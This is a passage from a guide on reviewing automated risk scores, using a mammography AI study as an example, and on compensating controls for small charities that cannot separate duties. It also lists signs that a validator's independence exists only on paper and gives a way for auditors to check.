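When a risk score determines how closely each case is reviewed, a wrong decision with a low score gets the lighter review. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of past mammograms, found that a newer version of one system gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had caught, up from 87.1% for an older version. But it gave that score to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, compared with 45.0% before. The upgrade made the score better at identifying cancers that radiologists were already finding. Some interval cancers were not visible at screening, so no score could have identified them all. Still, an agency that grades its reviews should fully review a random sample of the cases scored as low-risk.

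In MASAI a radiologist read every examination, including the low-risk ones. An agency that doesn't review its 800 straightforward findings at all leaves eight people wrongly accused. It should at least make their appeals easy, and it should review every finding that carries a heavy penalty.

### Compensating controls for small organisations

A charity with three staff can't keep ten duties apart. It can use compensating controls, substitute safeguards for duties that an organisation cannot separate. Say the charity gives emergency grants and uses purchased software to score applications for fraud:

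| Duties that one person holds | Substitute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a grant and hearing the complaint | A trustee or a neighbouring charity hears complaints, and every refusal letter explains how to reach them | Applicants who don't complain get no second look |
| Choosing the software and judging its accuracy | Another charity re-decides 60 old applications a year without seeing the scores | A clean sample still allows an error rate of 5% |
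| Making decisions and keeping the records | The software sends the treasurer a copy of each entry that staff can't alter | The treasurer has to read them |
| Handling the same applicants all year | A colleague takes over all the cases for two weeks | Mistakes that don't surface in those weeks stay hidden |

Two charities can do most of this for each other for free, though it takes time. If a third charity joined, no two would review each other directly, so favours would be harder to trade.

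Most compensating controls work after the decision. That is acceptable for a grant that the charity can pay three weeks late with an apology, but not for a decision that makes a family homeless, because a correct answer next month won't get them their home back. For decisions like that, even a very small organisation should pay an outsider to review each case before it acts, or leave the decision to a body that can arrange such a review.

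### Signs that the separation exists only on paper

An organisation chart can show two separate boxes when only one judgement takes place. An auditor can look for these signs in a day or two, mostly from the software's records:

- Nobody can name a decision that the validator stopped, and nobody has ever seeded an error.
- Approvals come in bursts, with less time between them than it takes to open a file.
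- The validator's reasons repeat the generator's wording, including its spelling mistakes.
- The validator has never asked for a document that wasn't already in the file.
- Approvals continue at the usual rate while the validator is on holiday, which suggests that somebody else has the password or that the software approves cases when time runs out.
- One developer can change both the scoring program and the program that checks it.
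- Reviewers settle disagreements by talking, and the records show only the final answer.
- The validator has reported the same fault three times and the organisation has changed nothing.
- The manager whose results depend on the classifications decides whether to renew the validator's contract.

Some of these have innocent explanations. A validator may work through simple cases quickly on a Friday afternoon, and a deputy may have covered the holiday with a proper login. The auditor can check by picking ten approved cases at random and asking the validator, with the file open and the generator's reasons hidden, what evidence would have led to a rejection. A validator who read the files should be able to answer for most of the cases.
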